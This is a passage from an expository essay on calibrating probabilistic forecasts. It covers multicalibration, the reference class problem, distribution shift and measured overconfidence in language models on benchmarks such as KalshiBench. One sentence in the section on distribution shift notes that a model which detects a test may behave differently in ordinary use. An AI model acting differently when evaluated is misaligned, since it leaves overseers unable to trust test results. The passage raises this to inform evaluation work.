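E[ h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for chosen weighting functions h, where C(X) is the prediction set. If h is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this means exact coverage within the group. If h is any function that is never negative, it means correct coverage after a shift that makes each kind of case more or less common in proportion to h. Allowing every possible h would bring back the impossible requirement of coverage for each input.

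Gibbs, Cherian and Candès let the user choose a finite list of functions and guarantee coverage for all weighted sums of them at once. Ordinary conformal prediction uses a single margin, but their method uses the chosen functions to fit a margin that varies with the input. The functions can mark groups that may overlap, so the same prediction sets can be valid for chemistry experiments, for new labs and for experiments with viruses. For richer families of functions, where exact coverage can't be achieved, they estimate the coverage error.

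A guarantee for each group improves on an average over everything, especially for an evaluator who knows which groups matter, but it is still an average within each group. Like oversampling, it helps only with groups that someone has thought of and found cases from, and a group with little data gets very wide prediction sets.

### Does a single case have a probability?

So far the target has been P(Y = 1 | X = x), which depends on what X includes. Programs C and D in the first table differ only because D uses the lab's experience. A program that also used the age of the equipment would have another target.

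Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One experiment belongs to many classes, such as chemistry experiments, experiments in new labs and experiments with old equipment, and the failure rate may be different in each. Philosophers usually consider this a problem for the view that probabilities are frequencies. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that it also affects the main alternatives, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, at least in the versions meant to guide reasoning and action. He proposes to solve one half of the problem by treating conditional probability as basic. This experiment then has no single probability of failing, only a probability of failing given one description or another. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which description to rely on when making a decision.

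That remaining question is difficult because a narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer examples. The narrowest class contains only the case itself. For a novel question, even a fairly broad class may contain no other examples, and a class broad enough to contain some may be so broad that its frequencies are of little use.

*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2017) distinguishes two approaches to individual probability. One starts with frequencies in groups and applies them to individuals, which leads to the reference class problem. The other starts with forecasts for individuals and checks them against the frequencies in many groups. Dawid had shown in 1985 that if two forecasters with the same information both remain calibrated on every subsequence that a computable rule could select, their forecasts must eventually agree. This gives individual probabilities a kind of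 objectivity relative to the available information. But the agreement is guaranteed only in the limit of an infinite sequence, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the forecasts. Dawid concluded that individual risk remains an elusive concept.

Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein give a version for finite data in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023). They accept that individual probabilities are unknowable but show that two people with access to the same data need not go on disagreeing about them. Suppose that two models differ by more than 20 points on 10% of questions. On at least 5% of questions, the same model must then be the higher one. The models' average forecasts for those questions are more than 20 points apart, so the observed frequency must be at least 10 points away from one of them. Shifting that model's forecasts to match the frequency lowers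 its Brier score by at least

0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005.

If both models start with a Brier score of at most 0.25, this can happen no more than 1,000 times before the scores would reach zero. The process therefore has to stop, and when it does, the models differ by more than 20 points on fewer than 10% of questions. (In practice the frequencies are estimates, so the exact figures are somewhat less favourable.)

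The result is a good answer to the worry that two equally accurate models could contradict each other about a large share of individuals, with no basis for choosing between them. It is less help with rare questions. The two parties choose the 10% tolerance, and the models could disagree on every question in a class that makes up one question in 10,000 and still be well within it. To lower the tolerance to one in 10,000, the parties would need reliable frequencies for sets that make up only one question in 20,000. Models that agree can also both be wrong. Two copies of Program B agree perfectly from the start, but both are 40 points too low for chemistry experiments in new labs.

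## What does multicalibration add, and where does it stop?

Suppose members of a poor community repay mortgages less often than average, and a lender assigns the community's overall repayment rate to every member. The forecasts are calibrated for the community, but they are too low for members who would almost certainly repay. To protect those members, the forecasts would also have to be calibrated for smaller groups that the data can identify. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) formalized this requirement as multicalibration and gave an algorithm that achieves it. They were concerned with discrimination, but the same requirement applies to kinds of question as well as groups of people.

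### Calibration on overlapping groups

Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be calibrated at once within every group on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap. Let g(X) be 1 if a case belongs to a group and 0 otherwise. The multicalibration error, in the form used by *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), is

max over groups g of Σᵥ | E[ g(X) · 1{f(X) = v} · (v − Y) ] |.

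For each group, the formula multiplies the gap at each forecast value v by the share of all cases that belong to the group and received that forecast, then adds the results. The error is the largest of these sums. If the only group on the list is the group of all cases, the formula gives the ordinary ECE.

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement. It asks only that the average forecast within each group be right, so it limits

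| E[ g(X) · (f(X) − Y) ] |

and lets errors at different forecast values cancel.

The four kinds of experiment in the previous section show the difference. They were equally common, with failure rates of 90% (chemistry in new labs), 50% (chemistry in experienced labs), 50% (biology in new labs) and 10% (biology in experienced labs). If the list contains chemistry, biology, new labs and experienced labs, a program that forecasts 100%, 40%, 40% and 20% respectively for the four kinds is multiaccurate, because its average forecasts of 70% for chemistry and new labs and 30% for biology and experienced labs are all correct. But half of the experiments given a 40% forecast fail, so the program is not even calibrated.

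In this example, only the four exact rates are perfectly multicalibrated, although no group on the list isolates a single kind of experiment. Every multiaccurate set of forecasts has the form 90 + t, 50 − t, 50 − t and 10 + t, with t between −10 and 10. The two chemistry forecasts differ for every t in that range, so multicalibration requires each to match its exact rate, which means t = 0.

Overlapping groups do not always have this much power. If the true rates were 70%, 30%, 30% and 70%, every group on the list would have an average rate of 50%. A program that always predicted 50% would be perfectly multicalibrated on those groups, yet 20 points off the true rate for every experiment. The evaluator would have to add a group such as "chemistry in new labs" to expose the error.

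### The patching algorithm

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues repeatedly finds a gap and removes it:

1. Start with any forecaster, such as a trained model or a constant 50%, and divide its forecasts into levels.
2. For each group and each level, compare the mean forecast with the observed frequency among the group's cases at that level. These cases form a cell.
3. If a cell is large enough and its gap exceeds the tolerance, shift all the forecasts in the cell by the gap.
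4. Repeat until no such cell remains.

It is not obvious that this ever ends. A shift that helps one group can harm an overlapping one, and shifted cases move to other levels, where they may create new gaps. The proof that it does end uses the squared error. Let a cell contain a share c of all cases, with forecast e and event frequency o. As in the derivation of Murphy's decomposition, any number v stated for these cases has an average Brier score of (v − o)² + o(1 − o). Moving the forecast from e to o therefore lowers the cell's score by (o − e)², and the overall score by

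c × (o − e)²,

because no other forecast changes. The Brier score cannot fall below zero. If the forecaster starts at 50% for every case, its score is 0.25, so there can be at most 0.25/τ shifts that each lower the score by at least τ. For τ = 0.001, that is 250.

The proof also shows that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, since every shift improves the Brier score. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same holds for any proper score, though the forecaster becomes more complex with each shift.

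Take a group that makes up 10% of cases and has a true rate of 60%, while the other cases have a rate of 20%. The base rate is 24%, so a forecaster that always says 24% has an ECE of zero. With enough data to know the true rates, the algorithm corrects it in two shifts:

| Cell | Share of cases | Forecast | True rate | New forecast | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group, at 24% | 10% | 24% | 60% | 60% | 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.01296 |
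| All cases still at 24% | 90% | 24% | 20% | 20% | 0.9 × 0.04² = 0.00144 |

The first shift also removes the cancellation that had made the forecaster look calibrated, so the remaining cases now show a gap. Together, the shifts lower the Brier score from 0.1824 to 0.168.

If the group shrinks to one case in 10,000, the constant forecast becomes 20.004%, and correcting it for the group would lower the Brier score by 0.0001 × 0.4² = 0.000016. On a sample of 10,000 cases, chance moves the measured score by about 0.0024, or 150 times as much. Comparing the old and new forecasts on the same cases removes most of this noise, but the remaining noise is still more than twice the gain.

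The sample will also contain only about one case from the group, so the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%. Shifting the forecast to 0% would leave it 60 points off, and shifting it to 100% would leave it 40 points off, which is no better than before. The algorithm therefore has to skip such small cells. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee calibration only for groups above a minimum share γ, and the number of samples required grows as 1/γ^(3/2). Lowering the minimum from 10% to 0.01% multiplies that number by about 30,000.

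Using the same data for many shifts creates another problem. Each shift changes the levels, so the data determine which cells the algorithm examines next, and it may correct accidents of the sample. Fresh data for every shift would solve this, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the algorithm can learn from the sample. It submits its current forecast for a cell and receives a slightly randomised correction only if the forecast is clearly wrong. They prove that forecasts learned this way stay multicalibrated on new cases, with far fewer samples than drawing fresh data for every shift would need.

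Searching the list can also take a long time. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million groups defined by four of them. A learning algorithm can sometimes find a gap by looking for a pattern in the forecaster's errors instead of checking every group. But according to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, this learning problem is believed to be intractable for some lists.

### How much data does multicalibration need?

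*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* determines how many random samples a learner needs, in the worst case, to reach a multicalibration error of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number is 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow with 1/ε. Ordinary calibration needs only 1/ε², because a learner can estimate the base rate and always forecast that. For an error of 0.01, these formulas give a million samples for multicalibration and 10,000 for ordinary calibration.

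The lower bound comes from a problem with about 1/ε kinds of case, each with a higher true rate than the last. The list of groups is fairly short, but a forecaster with low multicalibration error on it must be close to the true rate for almost every kind. Estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, and there are about 1/ε rates to estimate, so the total is about 1/ε³ cases.

With a fixed number of groups, the rate falls back to 1/ε², because the learner can sort cases by exactly which groups they belong to and forecast the observed frequency for each combination. Three groups produce at most eight combinations, so an error of 0.01 takes about 80,000 samples. Ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations and require about ten million samples, at which point the general method needs fewer.

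Long lists cost surprisingly little. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the rate for long lists of groups as

(log |G|)/ε² + 1/ε³,

where |G| is the number of groups. At an error of 0.01, going from a thousand groups to a million adds less than a tenth to the total. They also show that learners need fewer samples if they settle for forecasts that are multiaccurate on the list but calibrated only overall.

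The first methods to reach the 1/ε³ rate produce random forecasts, which is a problem for someone who relies on a single answer. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) repeats an example by Noarov and Roth with two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. In the first case, the forecaster says 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and in the second it does the reverse. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a user who asks about the same case twice may get 33% and then 67%. If the forecaster had to give each case a fixed answer of 1/3 or 2/3, its calibration error would be at least 1/6, but a learner can choose other values. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that deterministic forecasters can also reach the 1/ε³ rate, whereas the best earlier method for them needed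 about 1/ε⁶.

Some users need more than a probability. A hospital might want to know how long a patient will stay, how variable that is, and how likely a very long stay is. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study forecasts of several such quantities, each defined relative to the earlier ones. Variance shows why they have to be forecast together. If one kind of accident always costs $1 million and an equally common kind always costs $2 million, the correct variance is zero for each. But the accidents with a forecast variance of zero include both kinds, and their pooled costs do vary. Forecasting the mean as well keeps the two kinds apart. For k quantities, where k is at least two, the required number of samples is about 1/ε^(k+2):

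| Requirement | Samples, without constants and logarithms | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration of a probability | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration of a probability | 1/ε³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Multicalibration of a quantile and the average loss beyond it | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Multicalibration of mean, variance and skewness | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | 10 billion |

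The average loss beyond a high quantile is a natural measure of how severe a disaster could be, so the third row is discouraging for anyone who wants reliable forecasts of severity as well as probability.

### Small groups hardly count

All of these rates refer to an error that the formula weights by group share. If a group has share s, its sum in the formula is s times the ECE within the group. A multicalibration error of ε therefore allows an average gap of up to

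ε / s

inside the group. An error of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 points in a group that makes up 10% of cases. In a group that makes up 1%, it allows a gap of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. For the rare class with a share of one in 10,000, a developer who wanted a gap of at most 5 points would need an error of 0.000005.

At the worst-case rate, that would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ samples, but this figure is misleading for a single group known in advance. If all its members receive the same forecast, the evaluator only has to estimate one frequency. With 1/d² cases from the group, the standard error is at most d/2, so a gap of d will usually be visible. Collecting that many cases takes about

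1 / (s × d²)

random samples. For the group in the worked example, with a share of 10% and a gap of 36 points, that is about 80. For the rare class and a gap of 5 points, it is four million, or only 400 cases if the evaluator can collect them directly. The 1/ε³ rate describes the hardest lists of groups and should not discourage anyone from checking one important group.

The original definition of multicalibration does not have this weakness, because it limits the gap relative to the size of the group. It still needs enough cases from each group, so it sets a minimum group share. Readers of a multicalibration claim should therefore check whether the error is weighted by share and what the size of the smallest group is.

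### Does it help real models?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared two multicalibration algorithms with ordinary training and with simple recalibration methods such as isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from old probabilities to new ones without using group membership. They used five tabular datasets, two text datasets and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each. On the tabular datasets alone, they ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models. The figures below are for the group with the largest calibration error, measured by a smoothed version of ECE. The multicalibration figures are for the better of the two algorithms.

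| Model and task | Ordinary training | Multicalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes classifier, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT language model, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56 network, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Multicalibration helped models that were already badly calibrated, but so did isotonic regression. It made no statistically significant difference for neural networks trained on tabular data. It was more useful for the larger text and image models, where one multicalibration algorithm reduced calibration error for the worst group in five of six experiments. In the best case, a model that detects cancer in tissue images, this error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

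These results partly support the view that good training alone gives multicalibration. But the neural network for medical visits had an overall error of only 0.024, less than a third of its error on the worst group. Some of that difference is probably chance, since small groups tend to show larger gaps by chance and the table shows the worst of many groups. Post-processing also uses data that could have trained the model. On mortgage applications, the setting that was best for the worst group was about two percentage points less accurate. This does not contradict the proof that patching lowers squared error, because the model being patched started out worse.

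Hansen and colleagues left out groups below 0.5% of the data because the algorithms tend to overfit small groups. A class that makes up one in 10,000 cases is fifty times smaller than that limit, so their study contains no evidence about it.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, the source of the earlier example about capitals and citations, used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence scores. According to Hansen and colleagues, that study also had trouble with the standard algorithm and dealt with it by stopping early and adapting the bins to the data. Both studies suggest that the method can work for large models but needs careful tuning.

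The largest application is at Meta. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs on hundreds of models there and makes over a million predictions per second. Users only choose features, such as age and country, and the method looks for miscalibrated combinations, so they don't have to define groups. It trains a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and gives them the model's current forecast as an extra feature. A tree can then pick out a group such as "users under 25 with a forecast above 20%", which is a cell in the patching algorithm. The method repeats this with the corrected forecasts and stops when the score on held-out data no longer improves.

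On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a simple model's multicalibration error by an average of 56% across a large collection of groups generated from the features. The patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4%. On short lists of groups that the patching algorithm received explicitly, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the patching algorithm by 36%. These tests measured error by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, so a slight gap in a huge group could outweigh a large gap in a tiny one.

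In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it lowered ECE for 86%, and the median change was a 54% reduction. For the worst tenth of models, ECE rose by at least 7.5%. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models with worse results and found that most had data setup mistakes, such as training and test sets from different populations.

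MCGrad's protection against overfitting also limits its ability to correct forecasts for rare classes. By default, a tree may treat a set of cases separately only if it contains at least 160 of them and the sum of f(1 − f) over their forecasts f is at least 20. At a forecast of 1%, each case adds 0.0099 to the sum, so the set needs about 2,000 cases. The earlier example had a million actions, of which 100 belonged to a rare class with a 1% forecast and a 40% rate of harm. At that frequency, MCGrad would need about 20 million actions in total before it could correct the class separately, though ten cases from the class would be enough to expose the error. The rule is sensible for advertising and content ranking, but a developer worried about rare disasters would have to relax it or check the class separately.

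Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) recently proved, in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, that this type of method achieves multicalibration for every group in a class, and not only on average over the groups, if two conditions hold. The trees must be able to adjust a group's forecasts within a chosen range without changing other forecasts, and the final forecasts must be rounded to a limited set of values. Without the rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large, for the same reason that a slight tilt moved ECE from zero to one half. If the trees can only adjust a whole group at once, the result is multiaccuracy.

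### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Calibration can be described by comparing the real world with a simulated one, where a coin toss decides each outcome and the forecaster's stated probability is the chance of "yes". Gopalan and Hu explain that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when pairs of forecast and outcome have the same distribution in both worlds, so an observer who sees only those pairs cannot tell the worlds apart. Multicalibration means that the observer still cannot tell them apart after also learning which cases belong to any single group on a specified list. An observer who knew several memberships at once might be able to, because a combination of groups need not be on the list. This view comes from 2021 work by Dwork and colleagues on outcome indistinguishability.

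It gives multicalibration a clear meaning for someone who cannot know the true probabilities. Outcomes simulated from the forecaster's predictions pass every test on the list, although a test outside the list might still expose the forecaster. Suppose an observer knows about the rare class and guesses "real" whenever a case belongs to it and ends in harm. The probability of that guess is only 0.000039 higher in the real world than in the simulated one, which is the most that the class could add to the ECE. If every case came from the rare class, the difference would be 0.39. A forecaster can therefore be almost indistinguishable from reality on random questions even when it is easy to distinguish from reality on the questions that matter most.

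Multicalibration on a rich class of groups also helps with decisions. Gopalan and Hu connect it to omniprediction, which requires one forecaster to do at least as well as any alternative in a given class, for many loss functions. A developer could then give the same forecasts to users with different loss functions, without training a model for each.

### Moving to a new population

Since multicalibration covers many groups, it can also protect against changes in how common they are. Suppose the group with a true rate of 60% in the worked example grows from 10% to 30% of cases. The base rate rises from 24% to 32%. A forecaster that always predicts 24% is now eight points too low, although it was perfectly calibrated before. The corrected forecaster still predicts 60% and 20% for the two groups, so its average forecast rises to 32%.

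Kim and colleagues call the general result universal adaptability, in a 2022 paper that Hansen and colleagues cite among the benefits of multicalibration. Let w(X) be how many times more common a case is in the new population than in the old one. If the probability of the event for a given X stays the same, then

E_new[ f(X) − Y ] = E_old[ w(X) · (f(X) − Y) ].

The right side has the same form as the multiaccuracy condition, with the weight w in place of the group indicator g. So if the forecaster is multiaccurate for a class of functions that contains w, its average forecast is also correct in the new population. If it is multicalibrated for that class, its forecasts are also calibrated there. Importance weighting requires the evaluator to know the new population, but here one forecaster works for every population whose weights are in the class.

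The guarantee weakens as the weights grow. In the example, w is 3 inside the group and about 0.78 outside it. If a rare class grows from 0.01% to 10% of questions, w is 1,000 inside the class, and an error of 0.001 in the old population can become an error of 1 in the new one. If the class did not exist in the old population, no finite weights can turn the old population into the new one, so the result does not apply.

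### Which groups can the list include?

A developer cannot demand calibration on every possible group, because only a perfect forecaster could achieve it. Hansen and colleagues point out that for any imperfect forecaster, someone could define a group of all the cases it got wrong. A reasonable list therefore includes only groups that someone could recognise before the outcomes are known, just as evaluators should not select test cases by their outcomes.

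Somebody must then think of the groups, or at least of the features that define them. Because a longer list takes few extra resources, it makes sense to include every group that might matter, and combinations of them. But groups can depend only on information the forecaster receives. If a laboratory's proposals don't mention how old its equipment is, no group can separate old equipment from new.

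Adding groups to the list also does not add cases. By the rule of three, showing that a group's rate of harm is below 1% takes about 300 harmless cases from that group, however many groups are on the list. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may give no meaningful guarantee for a group with too few past examples.

The strange laboratory proposal from the beginning would still belong to some groups on the list, such as biology experiments or experiments with viruses. If the forecaster is multicalibrated and forecasts a 1% chance of harm, about 1% of the experiments with that forecast in each of these groups end in harm. Nearly all of those experiments are routine, so the proposal's own risk could be much higher, and no finite test could rule this out without further assumptions. The developer could add a group for experiments with this particular pathogen. But if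 the data contain no such experiments, the group's share is zero, and any forecast for it satisfies the requirement.

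## Does calibration carry over to questions unlike the test set?

Routine laboratory experiments could carry the same risks in two possible worlds, while experiments with an unfamiliar pathogen almost never cause harm in one and almost always do in the other. If the test set contains no experiments with this pathogen, the evaluator sees the same data in both worlds. A forecaster that learned from the same data in each world also gives the same forecast in both.

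Let a and b be the probabilities of harm for such an experiment in the two worlds, and let v be the forecast. Whatever v is,

|v − a| + |v − b| ≥ |a − b|,

so in at least one world the forecast is off by at least half the distance between a and b. If harm is impossible in one world and certain in the other, a forecast of 50% is 50 points off in both, and any other forecast is further off in one of them. More tests on routine experiments would not help, because the two worlds agree about all of them.

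Assuming that similar questions have similar probabilities helped with the open and the fixed world, but it helps little with an experiment unlike any tested one. Anyone who trusts the forecast for such an experiment relies on a further assumption connecting untested questions to tested ones. Which assumption they need depends on how the questions have changed.

### How the questions can change

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the questions a system receives in use differ from those in its training or test data. The mildest form is a new mix of familiar questions. Suppose the test covered both chemistry and virus experiments, the risk of each kind stays the same, and users start to submit more virus experiments. The evaluator has evidence about both kinds and can reweight it. Because of universal adaptability, a multicalibrated forecaster may stay calibrated even without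 reweighting.

The relation between question and answer can also change. A certain kind of bill might have had a 60% chance of passing in one parliament but a 20% chance after an election. P(Y = 1 | X = x) has then changed, although the questions X look the same. A forecaster that still gives 60% is now 40 points too high, and only new outcomes can show the error. Describing the questions more fully sometimes solves this problem. If X included which party holds the majority, the election would change only the mix of questions, provided that the test had covered majorities of both parties.

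The hardest case is a question with no tested counterpart, such as the strange laboratory proposal. Here the two-worlds argument applies in full.

All of this assumes that the forecaster behaves the same way in testing and in ordinary use. A model that detects a test may answer differently in ordinary use, and its test results would then be poor evidence of its calibration there, even on identical questions.

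### Image classifiers on altered images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published an early large study of calibration on data unlike the training set, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on versions distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The correct labels were still known after distortion, so the researchers could measure calibration as the images became less familiar.

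A classifier can stay calibrated on distorted images if its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. In the experiments, accuracy fell and ECE rose as distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on ordinary images, gave a low ECE on ordinary and mildly distorted images, but ECE rose significantly with stronger distortion. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better on strongly distorted images, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help.

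Choosing a method by its results on familiar images could also lead to the wrong choice. In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, one approximate Bayesian method had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but did best on strongly altered digits. Ovadia and colleagues also gave the digit classifiers images from a different dataset, for which no digit was the right answer. Most methods still produced confident predictions.

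Newer classifiers show the same tendency. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that two language models fine-tuned to recognise emotions in text had an ECE of about 0.13 on texts from the training domain and between 0.195 and 0.226 on texts from other domains. Temperature scaling, which has to be fitted to cases with known answers, lowered these figures to about 0.05 and 0.06.

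### Calibration across several domains

If a forecaster will be used in new domains, one natural precaution is to require calibration in each of several existing ones. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give the example of a classifier that assigns a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be relying on something whose meaning varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays. Its forecasts could be badly wrong in a third hospital.

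A forecaster that is calibrated in each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. In every domain, the event happens with frequency v among the cases given probability v, so the same is true in the mixture. Extending this result to domains that are not mixtures of the originals requires assumptions. Wald and colleagues assume that no relevant variable is unobserved and that the domain affects the outcome only through the observed features.

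Under these assumptions, they prove a result for linear classifiers whose features follow normal distributions within each outcome. Suppose d of the features have an unstable relation to the outcome. If the classifier is calibrated in more than 2d domains, and the domains are not related in some exceptional way, then it must ignore all the unstable features. It is then also calibrated in every other domain of this kind. With 50 unstable features, this would take more than 100 hospitals. Real systems are not linear, but on four datasets with realistic shifts between domains, training or adjusting models for calibration across domains improved their performance on unseen domains.

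The theorem avoids the two-worlds argument by ruling out one of the worlds. It assumes that there is no new hospital where the stable features also change their meaning, and data from the old hospitals cannot confirm this assumption.

An evaluator could instead sample domains. If the evaluator picks 20 at random from all the domains in which people will use the model, and accurately measures an ECE below 0.05 in each, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of the domains have an ECE of 0.05 or more. Lowering the 14% to 1% would take 299 domains. In practice, researchers test domains for which they have data, so their sample is not random, and the least familiar domains are the most likely to be missing.

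### Measurements on language models

Questions about future events are a convenient test for language models, because no model can have memorised the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Nel drew a random sample of 300 questions that were settled after October 1, 2025, the latest date covered by the training data of the five models in the study. Each model gave an answer and a probability of "yes".

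The reported ECE ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. On a test of this size, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Nel also reports the Brier skill score, the proportion by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a constant forecast at the base rate. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, of 0.057. The other four models would have done better by always saying 40%, the share of questions with the answer "yes".

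The highest error figures are probably inflated. In one table, GPT-5.2 was wrong 28% of the time when its confidence was above 90%, but another table gives its accuracy in that range as 34%. Both figures could be correct if GPT-5.2 often answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer, while the scoring treated the number as the probability of "yes". Some other models' figures conflict in a similar way. Even on this reading, GPT-5.2 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%. More than 60% of the questions were about sports, politics or entertainment, so the kinds of question were familiar although the outcomes were new.

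*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested newer models as agents that answer questions from either clean or buried evidence. Going by the published results for each confidence range, Claude Fable 5's accuracy was 8.9 points lower with buried evidence, but its average confidence was only 3.6 points lower. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy was 4.1 points lower and its average confidence 0.8 points lower. Each condition had about 120 answers, so chance could explain part of these differences. Chance is less likely to explain why GPT-5.6-Sol's confidence averaged 98.5% with clean evidence when 83% of its answers were right.

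Khaitan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures, which were harder still. The probabilities it stated implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9. If the probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of so few successes would have been about one in 10²⁴. The model often mistook a plausible reduction to a simpler problem for a full proof. Its ranking was still useful, since it settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70.

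| Model | Questions | Number | Average confidence | Correct or solved | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Clean evidence | 123 | 91.8% | 89.4% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried evidence | 118 | 88.2% | 80.5% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Clean evidence | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Buried evidence | 123 | 97.7% | 78.9% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Future events | 300 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 0.12 |
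| GPT-5.2 | Future events | 300 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 0.40 (probably inflated) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 87 | 61.7% | 10.3% | 0.51 |

The model picked only conjectures that it rated at 50% or higher, but this selection does not explain its poor calibration. A forecaster that is calibrated on a large pool of problems is also calibrated on those it rates at 50% or higher, because calibration has to hold for every probability it uses. The selection does affect the average. If the researchers had added 900 famous problems that the model correctly considered hopeless, the ECE would have fallen from 0.51 to about 0.05 without any change to the 87 bad forecasts.

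In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested fourteen models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer. A quarter were about invented people, places or works, a quarter about events after the models' training, a quarter about obscure facts, and a quarter about values that the researchers had blacked out in a document. Among the answers the models gave without hedging, the ECE ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B.

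For the invented subjects and blacked-out values, every unhedged answer is wrong, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The overall figures are also hard to compare between models, because each model's figure covers only the questions it answered without hedging. That was about a quarter of the questions for Claude 5 Sonnet and almost three quarters for GPT-4o mini. Still, an ECE of 0.74 means the model was highly confident about answers that were nearly all wrong.

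### Does training for calibration transfer?

Most of these results show overconfidence, but a study of biological evidence suggests that lowering models' confidence would not work as a correction everywhere. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. They used 2,000 test cases from each of three fields: the effects of drugs on genes in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells depend on, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

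Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The test design may explain some of this, because Igoe and colleagues made exactly half of the hypotheses in each field true. A model that gave low probabilities on the basis that most hypotheses fail would therefore score as too pessimistic. However, telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking true hypotheses above false ones.

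The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3, with proper scoring rules. Its best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. To test whether the training would carry over to a new field, they trained on two fields and tested on the third. This model kept between 26% and 70% of the performance of one trained on all three, depending on the field. Splitting the Brier score into its components showed that calibration had carried over but the ability to separate true hypotheses from false ones had not.

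This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the base rate was 50% in all three fields, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has learned this rate can give forecasts close to 50% in a field it knows nothing about and still be calibrated. If only 5% of the hypotheses in a new field were true, forecasts averaging 50% would be 45 percentage points too high. A better test would hold out a field with a different base rate and not tell the model that rate.

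Other training studies report partial transfer. In *CALIBER* (2026), training models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems also improved their calibration on science and trivia questions, but gaps remained. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the usual reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more accurate but worsened their ECE and Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of question. Fine-tuning on calibrated confidence statements substantially improved both measures. Researchers could confirm these gains only because they had the answers to the new questions.

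Lin and colleagues show that an agent can be calibrated at each step of a task without being calibrated about the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and correctly gives each a 90% chance of success. The whole task succeeds 35% of the time if the steps fail independently, but 90% of the time if they always fail together. Evaluators cannot distinguish these cases by testing single steps, so they need to test whole tasks of the length that users will assign.

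### Why a calibrated language model must invent facts

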